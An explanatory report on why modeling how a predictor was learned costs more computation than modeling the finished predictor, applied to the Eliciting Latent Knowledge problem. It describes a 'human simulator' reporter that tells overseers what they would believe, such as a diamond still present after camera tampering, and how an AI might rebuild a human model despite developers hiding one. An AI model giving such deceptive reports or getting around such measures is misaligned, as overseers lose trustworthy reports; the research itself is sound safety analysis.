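# Why modeling how a predictor was learned can cost far more than modeling the predictor

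## What is the difference between modeling a predictor and modeling how it was learned?

A predictor is any system that turns inputs into predictions or answers, such as a trained neural network or a person guessing tomorrow's weather. A computer program can represent a predictor in two ways. *Modeling the predictor* means representing the finished system directly, by its input-output behavior or its inner workings. *Modeling the learning process* means representing the system's starting state, the data it learned from and the rule by which it changed, then computing the finished system from these.

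Suppose a statistician fits a straight line, y = ax + b, through a million points on a graph. The finished predictor is two numbers, the slope a and the intercept b, which take 128 bits to store at the common precision of 64 bits per number. Its learning history is the million points, with two coordinates each, plus the fitting procedure, and the points alone take 128 million bits. Predicting from the line takes one multiplication and one addition, but someone who kept only the history would first have to redo the fit, which takes about six million arithmetic operations by the usual least-squares method.

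A short program can still take a long time to run. The Chudnovsky formula, which Yee and Kondo used for a 2013 computation described in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, gives the digits of pi as an infinite sum built from factorials, powers and a few constants. It fits on one line, and a plain program for it fits on a page. In 2025 StorageReview, a publication that tests storage hardware, computed 314 trillion digits, which would take about a quadrillion bits to write out. The run took 110 days on a server with 384 processor cores, according to Numberworld's page for *y-cruncher*, the software used for such records. That software is much longer than a page because speed needs extra code. The one-page program would give the same digits but take far longer.

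Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes a more extreme case, the search for the simple computer program that runs longest before it stops. The numbers involved in the latest record holder are too large to write out in standard mathematical notation.

Like the digits of pi, a learned system can be long to write out even when the process that produced it is short to describe. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, while the resulting models are large. The learning history is therefore shorter to describe than the model, the reverse of the fitted line. Much of the difference comes from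 the data. The statistician's points came from outside, so a description of the learning history has to list them all, whereas AlphaZero's practice games can be generated from the rules, the algorithm and a source of random numbers.

### Description length and running cost

These examples involve two separate quantities. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify something. *Runtime* is the amount of computation needed each time someone uses a representation to get an answer. The fitted line takes few bits to specify and little computation to use. The one-page pi program takes very few bits to specify but a great deal of computation to run.

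The best-known measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, with no limit on how long the program may run. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that finish within a set number of steps. Among these, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the information needed to specify what it leaves unpredicted. Allowing more steps can make this total shorter but never longer.

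One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computation needs only the rules and the starting grid to simulate every cell. Patterns such as "gliders" also emerge on the grid and move in regular ways. An observer with too little computation to simulate every cell can still predict a good deal by learning the types of pattern and how they interact. A catalog of patterns is longer than the rules but quicker to use.

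Running a short recipe once and saving the result produces a model of the finished predictor, which takes up the predictor's full length in storage. To keep the description short, one has to store only the recipe and rerun it each time the predictor is needed.

### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The first layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer's results are the output. The straight line above is roughly the simplest version of such a function, with one input and two weights, while large networks have many billions of weights.

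The weights' values before training, which are usually random, are called the *initialization*. Training then changes the weights gradually to bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and each *gradient step* adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with a single weight can illustrate one training step. Its output is the weight times the input. If the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, then the output is 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is −16, so a larger weight would reduce the error. If the training program increases the weight by 0.05 times the size of the slope, the weight goes from 1 to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Real training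 adjusts every weight at once, usually using a batch of examples, and repeats this for many thousands of steps.

Modeling how a network was learned means representing its initialization, training data and update rule, and carrying out every training step. Finzi and colleagues cite a common estimate that training a network with N weights on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, while running the finished network takes about 2N operations per token. Training therefore takes about 3D times as many operations as processing one token. If the network was trained on a trillion tokens, repeating the training to get a single token of output takes about as much arithmetic as running the finished network on three trillion tokens.

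The same description fits a person, though more loosely. The initialization is the inherited plan for the child's brain, the data are what the child sees, hears and does, and the update rule is whatever changes the connections between brain cells.

### The diamond and the camera

The choice between the two representations matters for a problem in AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train an AI to report facts it has worked out but people cannot check. In their example, a vault holds a diamond, and the building is full of sensors and machinery that can stop a thief. An AI operates the machinery because the work is too complicated for people. The AI contains a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show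 next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they like.

Some sequences of actions lead to footage that looks good even though the diamond is missing. A thief might put a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the predictor correctly forecasts this footage, its internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering, because the tampering determines what the camera will show. The people watching the footage can't see that computation.

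Developers might therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the AI that they train to answer questions about what the predictor has worked out, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To get training questions with known answers, they can let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and write the answers. They hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer correctly in hard ones.

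Christiano and colleagues describe two quite different reporters that could come out of this training. The *direct translator* puts the AI's own knowledge into human terms. In their example the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's computation and converts it to the matching human category, so its answers are honest. The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only the actions and the footage. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. (Christiano's posts from 2021 call these the intended and the instrumental model.)

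| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber tampers with the camera, then takes it | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain cases like those in the first two rows, where both reporters give the answer that the human wrote down. The reporters therefore have the same loss, and no gradient step that depends only on the answers can favor one over the other. Adding cases like the third row would not help, because the person labeling the footage would see a diamond and write "yes", which would count against the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator copies human mistakes in general, so it fits flawed data better than an honest reporter does.

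Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a formal version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the feedback need not come from a person. In one of their examples, a system learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's judgments. Even if every judgment in training is right, the data do not determine whether the system will go on to predict real faults or the faults the engineer would notice, and the two differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer. They first prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally is the simulator. Their second theorem is that if the evaluator is perfect in training but fallible elsewhere, a training method may still produce the simulator, provided that it does not favor some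 of the systems that perform optimally in training over others.

The second theorem shows that a dishonest outcome is possible, but gives no estimate of how likely it is. The proviso matters because actual training methods are not indifferent in this sense. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, they reach some more readily than others, and developers can add preferences of their own. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing a reporter's complexity and its computation time, which correspond closely to its description length and the computation needed to run it. They find ways either penalty could fail, but using such penalties makes it important to know how many bits it takes to describe a human simulator and how much computation the simulator needs.

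### Rebuilding a human model from human learning

Both figures depend on what the AI already contains. An AI that predicts a world with people in it will probably have a *human model*, a part that predicts what people believe, say or do. A reporter can reuse that part, so the human simulator needs little more than a connection to it. Christiano's post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers whether developers could prevent this by keeping the AI from learning enough about people to form a human model. Christiano doubts that developers could do this in practice, since anything people have made carries some information about how they think. Related proposals would prevent the reporter from using the human model, or make honest answers as easy to learn as imitation.

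But suppose one of these measures worked, and the AI either had no ready human model or could not use the one it had. Because a person is a predictor, the AI might still be able to rebuild a human model from how people learn. It would represent that learning, from the inherited brain plan through years of experience, and compute from it what an adult would believe about the footage.

Specifying this route might take fairly few bits. An AI with a detailed model of the world may already represent much of what it needs, including some biology and the surroundings in which children grow up, so the reporter would have to specify only how to put these together. This is a loose inference from the definitions above, because nobody fully understands how the brain changes with experience. If it is right, hiding the finished human model removes the ready-made copy, but the reporter could still use a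 short description of the same model. Any remaining protection would have to come from the computation required, since the AI would need to work through something like a human upbringing before it could predict whether a person would believe that the diamond is still there.

This report tests the thesis that a model of the learning process may take few bits to describe, sometimes fewer than the finished predictor, but need so much computation for each answer that an AI could not in practice represent a human's knowledge that way.

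## Is a training recipe a shorter description than the trained predictor?

The fitted line is much shorter than its learning history, while AlphaZero is much longer than the rules and algorithm that produced it. A large language model's training code is short, like AlphaZero's, but most of its data come from outside, like the statistician's points, so a full description of its training has to include those data.

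The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program written in one language can run in another if it comes with a translator, and the translator has a fixed length.

A network's weights are a string of bits, and training is one way to produce that string. A *training recipe* consists of the code that builds and trains the network, the random seed that fixes its initialization and the order of its data, and the data. Since the recipe is a program that outputs the weights, the shortest such program cannot be longer than the recipe:

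K(weights) ≤ code + seed + compressed data + constant

Each term is a length in bits, and the constant covers joining the parts and unpacking the data. The recipe gives exactly the same weights only if the computer does its arithmetic in a fixed order, because rounding errors depend on the order.

A program could also contain the weights and print them, so K(weights) is at most the length of the stored weights plus a constant. Neither bound gives K itself, which no procedure can compute for every string. Finzi and colleagues describe a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that any given proof system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity is above it. In practice, people can only compare the descriptions they know how to write.

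### Counting the bits

A network's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take 1.12 trillion bits. If the network was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the training data take 37.5 trillion bits even when compressed to an assumed 2.5 bits per token, about 33 times as much as the weights. The training code and seed add little, since even 10 megabytes of code is only 80 million bits and a seed is typically 64 bits.

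Sixteen bits per weight is also more than the network needs. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rounding methods reduce each weight to 4 bits or fewer with only a minor loss in performance. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of language models and estimated that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a lower estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on made-up biographies. Their models held about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times.

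| Description of the 70-billion-weight network | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Code, seed and compressed data | 37.5 trillion |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 1.12 trillion |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits each | 280 billion |
| Code and seed, for someone who already has the data | 80 million |

The recipe is the longest of these descriptions if it has to include the data. For someone who already has the 15 trillion tokens, the recipe needs only the code and the seed, which makes it the shortest description, about 14,000 times smaller than the 16-bit weights.

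### Prequential coding

Most of the 37.5 trillion bits specify details of the text that the network never retains. *Prequential coding* (short for "predictive sequential") estimates how much information the network takes from its data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978 and Philip Dawid in 1984.

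The method relies on a basic result of information theory. If two people share a model that gives an event the probability p, one can tell the other that the event happened in about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. A sender can then transmit a whole dataset as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and identical training code.
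2. The sender encodes the next example, using the probabilities that the current network gives.
3. The receiver decodes the example with an identical copy of the network.
4. Both train their copies on the example in exactly the same way, so the copies still match.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the data run out.

At the end the receiver has all the data and also the trained network, although the sender never sent a single weight.

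Suppose five successive training examples take 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits to encode, a total of 26. If the finished network could encode each of them in 3 bits, someone who already had that network would need only 15 bits for the data. The other 11 bits are an estimate of the information the network absorbed. A language model's loss is this code length per token, so on a graph of the loss during training, the total code length is the area under the curve, and the absorbed information is the area between the curve and its final level. For random data, this second area is almost zero because the loss never falls. It is also small for a very simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once and then stays flat.

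Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for this area from a published equation that relates a language model's loss to its number of weights and training tokens. They do not apply it to the network in the table, but doing so gives a final loss of about 2.7 bits per token, close to the 2.5 assumed above, and an area of about 0.62 trillion bits. By this estimate, the network absorbed less than 2 percent of the information in its compressed training data. Even that is probably too high, since it comes to about 9 bits per weight, and Morris and colleagues found that such models can hold only 3.6.

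The subtraction is not rigorous, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Both totals are upper bounds on the true complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on the difference between those complexities. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take longer to produce the network than the original training did.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, for networks that learn to label inputs, the area is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under certain conditions. This description length assumes that the recipient already has the inputs, and it uses the best possible code for the weights that the training method tends to produce from those inputs. The main condition is that the network fits its training labels well but does not memorize them so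 thoroughly that the weights nearly reveal them.

Nobody can check that condition directly for a realistic network, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the area predicts something measurable. Across 540 image classifiers, it had a correlation of about 0.92 with how much worse each network did on new images than on its training images. This is indirect support, since a quantity can predict performance without bounding a description length. Yang and colleagues did not test language models.

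### Measured code lengths

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) provided early measurements of how well neural networks compress data. At the time, their enormous number of weights seemed to conflict with the idea that a good model gives a short description of its data. In the paper's setup, Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of pictures he already has. For the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, the labels take 199,000 bits without any model. Prequential coding reduced this to 4,100 bits, and the resulting network classified 99.5 percent of new digits correctly. The weights of a network with similar accuracy took more than 8.6 million bits at 32 bits each.

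Blier and Ollivier compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, from 166,000 bits to 45,300, while the weights of a comparable network took more than 428 million bits. Exact prequential coding would require training a new network for every label, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out. They therefore sent the labels in blocks and retrained only between blocks.

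Their recipes are thousands of times shorter than the weights, but only because Bob already has the images. Each MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, so at 8 bits per pixel the uncompressed images total about 376 million bits, more than 40 times the size of the weights.

Qiu and colleagues measured the length of a recipe that has to supply all the data. They trained models with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each, which agrees with the count for the larger network. The code has to reproduce the exact training data, including every detail the model could not predict and did not learn.

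Their alternative, *requential coding*, replaces the real data with text or images that the model generates itself. It uses two models, a teacher that trains on real data and a student that the code will describe. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of possible training batches from a shared random seed. A selection rule picks one so that, over many repetitions, the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. The student trains on the chosen batch, and the code records only its number. If the two models mostly agree, the chosen batch is usually one of the first few, and identifying one of eight batches takes only three bits. The number may be much larger, and take more bits, if the models disagree strongly.

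This method used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding. The code was shorter than the same model's weights stored at 4 bits each. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, which is about the most compute-efficient ratio, the code took roughly 1 bit per weight, and this figure fell as the models grew. Larger models could reach a given loss with a shorter code than smaller ones. At 1 bit per weight, the code for the network in the table would be 70 billion bits, but that network was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight, so its code would probably be longer.

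A recipe can therefore be shorter than the weights even when it has to include the training data, as long as a similar network will do. The code reproduces the student exactly but the teacher only approximately, and rebuilding the student takes about as much computation as training it. Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without producing the code, because the search for suitable batches can become impossibly slow. A shorter description may exist, since their code also includes things the student learned and later forgot.

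How much of a dataset a model can learn depends on the kind of data. A dataset can be described by a model plus the details that the model doesn't predict. Finzi and colleagues use the term *epiplexity* for the length of the model when the whole description is as short as a computing limit allows. They used requential coding to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was detail that the models could not predict.

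### When the world model already holds the data

The last row of the table is an example of *conditional complexity*, written K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. It can be tiny even if x is long and complicated. Suppose x is a 1,000-character passage from an archive of a trillion characters. Someone who has the archive needs about 40 bits to specify where the passage starts and 10 more for its length. For a trained network, K(weights | data) is at most the combined length of the code and the seed, plus a constant.

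The same reasoning could apply to a person. Let *human* be a description of an adult's beliefs and habits of judgment, detailed enough to predict what the adult would say about the vault's camera footage. Let *world* be the contents of an AI's world model. K(human | world) is the number of bits the AI has to add to its world model to get a human model. Those bits could encode a program containing the brain's learning rule, its inherited starting state and a pointer to the time and place of a birth. The program would follow the child through the world model, apply the learning rule to everything the child saw and heard, and stop at adulthood. Running it would take a lot of computation.

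The pointer to a birth would take only about 81 bits. Picking out one of the roughly 510 trillion square meters of the Earth's surface takes 49 bits, and picking out one second in a century takes 32. Specifying the height as well would take a few more. The learning rule and the starting state would take more than the pointer, but the world model may already include much of the biology behind them. The experiences, which correspond to the 37.5 trillion bits of text, would add nothing to the description.

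A direct description could be far longer. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even one bit for each would take 100 trillion bits. But a useful model of a human doesn't have to reproduce every connection, so the real difference in length is smaller than this count implies.

This argument is an inference from the definition of conditional complexity, and no experiment has tested it. Its main assumption is that the world model contains the person's actual experiences in detail. If the recipe had to supply them, it would be enormously long. Twenty years of 16-hour days contain about 420 million seconds, so a record at a million bits per second, roughly the rate of an ordinary video call, would take about 420 trillion bits.

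Today's language models suggest that a good general model does not contain such a record. The 2.5 bits per token in the count above are what remains after a trained model has predicted as much of the text as it can. Someone who had the finished network would still need about 37 trillion bits to reconstruct its training data word for word. At 3.6 bits per weight, the network could hold less than 1 percent of that. Similarly, an AI might predict a great deal about childhood in general without holding the details of any particular childhood.

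If a world model did hold those details, it might not need the recipe. Much of what a child experiences is other people talking and acting, so a model that could reproduce these scenes would probably represent the people in them, and perhaps also the adult the child became. Pointing to that adult would then take about as many bits as pointing to the birth. The recipe saves many bits only if the world model contains the surroundings in which people learn but no adult that the AI can use, for instance because developers have blocked access to its human model.

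The program would also have to turn the contents of the world model into what the child sees and hears. If the AI represents the world by positions in space, like the predictor in the vault example, the program would need additional code to compute the view from a child's eyes, and nobody knows how much.

The AI might not need a real childhood, though. Requential coding works because a student model can learn from a random sample of suitable data instead of one specific dataset. Similarly, the AI might use its general model of the world and a random seed to generate a plausible childhood. The result would be a typical adult instead of a particular person, but that may be enough to predict that someone watching the footage would believe the diamond is still there. Predicting a security engineer who knows how this type of camera can fail would require a longer description, unless the world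 model already included the engineer's specialized training. The experiments with requential coding all used artificial neural networks, and nobody has shown that a brain's learning could be modeled with substitute experiences.

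## Why does a short recipe cost so much computation to use?

Someone who already has the training data can specify the 70-billion-weight network with 80 million bits of code and seed, instead of 1.12 trillion bits of weights. But the network has to be trained from that code and seed before anyone can use it to answer a question.

*Amortized computation* is work that someone does once, storing the result so that later uses take little computation. For example, people worked out printed tables of logarithms by hand, and for centuries afterwards navigators and engineers looked up the numbers instead of recalculating them. Similarly, a developer trains a neural network once and stores the weights, which the network uses for every later answer. A system that stores only the recipe has to repeat the training each time it is used.

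### The cost of one answer

The usual estimates for a model with N weights, 2N operations to process a token and 6ND to train on D tokens, come from counting the operations that involve each weight. Processing a token, called the *forward pass*, uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a *backward pass*, which works out how to change the weights. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. It takes more because the program computes both how the loss depends on each layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which come from the layer before. The total is 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

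Training a network with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The finished network processes a token in 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so one training run takes as many operations as processing 45 trillion tokens, three times the number used in training. If a question and its answer total 500 tokens, processing them takes 7 × 10¹³ operations with the stored weights and about 90 billion times as many with the recipe. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 0.07 seconds with the stored weights and 200 years with the recipe.

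These figures are approximate, but the errors are small compared with the gap. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, reports that the multiplier usually falls between 5 and 8 rather than being exactly 6. That would put the training run between 5.3 and 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' report on the open language model of that name, gives a more detailed count of 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for the 70-billion-weight version.

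Some networks use only part of their weights for each token. For these networks, N is the number of active weights, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). This reduces the compute for training and answering by the same factor, so the ratio is still 3D. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever worked, raises the ratio. The same paper counts three extra uses of compute for it: the model writes several answers to each problem, a reference copy of the model evaluates them, and the training program updates the weights.

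If the developer stores the weights and the network gives n answers, the cost per answer is

6ND/n + 2N × 500

The first term is each answer's share of the training computation, and it shrinks as n grows. The two terms are equal at 90 billion answers, or 90 for each of a billion users. Without storage, the first term stays at 6ND no matter how many answers people ask for.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* as a measure of how much computation it takes to produce an object from a short description. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history. More exactly, it is the running time of the fastest program that produces the object and is nearly as short as the shortest one that does.

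A string of random bits is shallow because no program much shorter than the string can produce it, and a program that stores the string and prints it runs quickly. A string of a million zeros is also shallow because a short loop can print it quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep because the known short programs for them are slow, but nobody has proved that a short, fast one doesn't exist.

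An object can have a long history without being deep. Finding the line fitted to a million points took six million operations, but a short, fast program can print its slope and intercept. Bennett gives the example of an old rock, which would be shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its aging.

"Close to the shortest" has to allow a definite number of extra bits, and the choice can greatly affect the depth. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, constructed a sequence of strings whose depth, at one allowance, grows faster than any computer program could calculate, but becomes computable when the allowance is raised by a single bit.

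Bennett's 2012 blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* also defines depth relative to another object. An object y is deep relative to x if every nearly shortest program for computing y from x is slow. This version suits a training recipe that takes the data as given, with x as the data and y as the weights. The two obvious programs for computing the weights are the recipe, which is slow, and a far longer program that prints them. The weights are deep relative to the data if no program about as short as the recipe runs much faster.

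That seems plausible for a large language model. Training is expensive, so developers have strong reasons to look for such a program, yet they still train their models step by step. They keep finding faster ways to train a network of a given quality, but these usually produce different weights. This shows that a good network needs less computation than people once thought, not that the original weights are shallow.

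Nobody is likely to prove soon that a particular system generates great depth from little memory. According to Bennett's post, known methods cannot do this because it is still unknown whether every problem a computer can solve in limited memory can also be solved quickly.

*Feasible Depth* cites a theorem by Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz that gives some theoretical support for expecting useful objects to be deep. The theorem uses a technical definition of usefulness and concerns infinite sequences, so it applies to a file of weights only by analogy. Bennett's post calls a deep object "wise" if it makes many other deep objects quick to compute. If trained weights are deep, they are probably wise, because answers that would take a whole training run to compute from the recipe take a fraction of a second from the weights. Bennett calls an input "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation that eventually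 ends. An ambitious input contains no evidence that anyone has carried out the computation, and may even be shallow. Training code that nobody has run is an example.

### Putting a price on time

Logical depth treats a program's running time and its length separately. Bennett considers this an advantage because it avoids an arbitrary choice of how many bits of length a unit of time is worth. But a developer who wants to know which representation an AI would use has to compare a short, slow program with a long, fast one, and the result depends on that choice.

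One answer comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, defines a quantity called *Kt*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

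Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log t, over all programs p that produce x

where |p| is the length of the program and t is its running time. With the length in bits and the logarithm in base 2, doubling the running time adds one bit. The training run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations therefore adds only about 82 bits. Answering from stored weights takes 7 × 10¹³ operations, which adds 46. The recipe saves more than a trillion bits of length and pays 36 extra bits for time, so under Kt it is far cheaper. Counting machine steps instead of arithmetic operations would hardly matter, since even a thousandfold error in the time changes the total by only ten bits.

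The logarithm comes from a method of searching for programs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes this method, Levin's search, which runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length l a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the available time. Suppose one program is 10 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, while another is 20 bits long and needs 10 steps. The first gets 1/1,024 of the time and finishes after about a million search steps. The second gets about a millionth of the time and finishes after about ten million, although it is a hundred times faster. Each extra bit halves a program's share, which delays it as much as doubling its running time would. Kt is the logarithm of the total search time.

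Kt therefore measures how hard it is to find a program and run it once. It is less suitable for a program that people run repeatedly, because they only have to find it once but every run takes time.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* penalizes running time at the same rate as Kt, although it sounds stricter. A prior assigns probabilities to possibilities before any data come in, and *The New AI* explains that this one is based on the fastest way of describing something instead of the shortest. The total probability of everything that no program can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, a program of length |p| and running time t contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t to the speed prior. Their own variant uses 2^(−|p|)/t. In both, doubling the time halves the contribution, which is the same one-bit penalty as in Kt. Schmidhuber's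 version also counts every bit of length twice, so it penalizes stored weights even more by comparison.

Filan and colleagues prove that, under their prior, programs whose running time grows faster than the best program's contribute less and less as a sequence gets longer. This doesn't remove the recipe either. A program that retrains before every answer takes 90 billion times as long as one that uses stored weights, but that factor doesn't grow with the number of answers, so the penalty stays at 36 bits.

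The recipe looks much worse if time is counted linearly. Eric Allender introduced a measure called *KT*, which *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) describes as the smallest sum of a program's length and the time it takes to produce any one bit on request. We can apply KT to a predictor if we imagine a list of its yes-or-no answers to every possible question. The program's length is then the description length, and the time for one bit is the time needed to compute one answer. The total is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the recipe and about 7 × 10¹³ for the stored weights.

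A fixed time limit, like the one Finzi and colleagues set, is simpler. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) uses one to define a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which only programs within the limit count, and only their length matters.

| How time counts | Stored weights | Code and seed | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.12 trillion | 80 million | Code and seed |
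| Kt: length plus logarithm of time | 1.12 trillion + 46 | 80 million + 82 | Code and seed |
| Speed prior: twice the length plus logarithm of time | 2.24 trillion + 46 | 160 million + 82 | Code and seed |
| KT: length plus time | 7.1 × 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Stored weights |
| Limit of 10¹⁵ operations per answer | 1.12 trillion | Over the limit | Stored weights |

KT's rate of one bit per operation is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on it. The stored weights have a lower total than the recipe under any linear penalty above about one bit per 5.6 trillion operations. So the important choice is between a logarithmic penalty and either a linear penalty or a fixed limit.

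### The price of time in a neural network

An ordinary neural network performs the same number of operations on every token, whatever values training gives its weights, so the closest match is a fixed limit on computation. To fit 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations into one pass at two operations per weight, a network would need about 3 × 10²⁴ weights, 45 trillion times as many as the network it was simulating.

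A network can also perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. With 80 layers, it performs about 80. Simulated training with a million updates, each going forward and backward through 80 layers, would have 160 million sequential steps, so the 80-layer network could reproduce the result only if there were a shortcut.

Below the limit, a longer computation still needs more weights, because each weight acts only once per token, and weights that serve one purpose are less available for others. Length and time therefore rise together, which is closer to KT than to Kt. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) describes a related theorem by Allender and colleagues about circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple logical operations and so resemble networks of fixed depth. By this theorem, KT and the size of the smallest circuit for the same task are polynomially related,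 so if one is small, the other can't be enormously large. The relation is loose, though, since the bound on circuit size involves the fourth power of KT. The theorem also doesn't show which circuit gradient descent would find.

The forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* adds a reason to think that networks can easily store extra bits in practice. Evolution had to fit the plan for a brain into a genome, which favored short descriptions. Gradient descent doesn't face a similar bottleneck, because current networks have many more weights than they need. The post acknowledges that shortness could still decide the outcome in tasks with few regularities to exploit, where a direct answer saves little computation, and that later training methods might restrict length more. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a network with little computation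 and many weights would tend to store results instead of recomputing them.

Christiano's post *a problem and three ideas* reaches a similar conclusion about another short description. It considers a model that specifies only part of itself and determines the rest by requiring two ways of answering questions to agree. The description is shorter, but the model has to solve a hard optimization problem every time someone uses it. Christiano would rather move that work into the learning algorithm, and can't see a general way for a preference for short models to achieve the same compression when computation during use is limited.

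These limits apply to one pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning can reuse its weights for each new token, and Finzi and colleagues note that its computation is then not limited to a fixed depth. In principle, a 70-billion-weight model could simulate the training run this way. But it would need at least 45 trillion tokens, even if it used every operation for the simulation, and generating them at 100 tokens per second would take about 14,000 years.

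An AI agent that can start programs on other computers faces neither of these limits. It could launch an actual training run, and companies do pay for runs of this size. The available hardware and money would still limit the agent, since they might cover one run but not a new one for every question.

### Running the recipe once and saving the result

After simulating the learning once, an AI would have good reason to save the finished predictor's weights and answer every later question from the saved copy. This avoids repeating the computation, but the saved copy is a model of the predictor, and the AI has to store its 1.12 trillion bits, or 280 billion if the weights are rounded.

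The instructions "train the network on first use, save it, and load it after that" are barely longer than the recipe alone. If developers penalized an AI for the length of its program but measured that length before the first use, they would not count the saved file. They would also have to limit the AI's memory, or clear it between answers, which would force the AI to repeat the full training each time.

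Saving also requires memory that lasts from one answer to the next. A network that only processes tokens can't normally change its own weights while it answers, so it would need files or some other lasting memory. With such memory, a reporter could answer a million training questions using one simulated training run, instead of the million runs it would need if its memory were cleared after each question.

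That first run would still take a lot of computation if the predictor is deep. Under Bennett's *slow growth law*, a fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability if the process is random. But copying something deep is easy. Bennett compares a flask of sterile nutrient, which won't soon produce life by itself, with a flask that has received one bacterium and quickly fills with more. Similarly, an AI that has access to a finished predictor, or to enough of its output, may not have to repeat the learning. What people write and say is this kind of output, because it comes from minds that have already done their learning.

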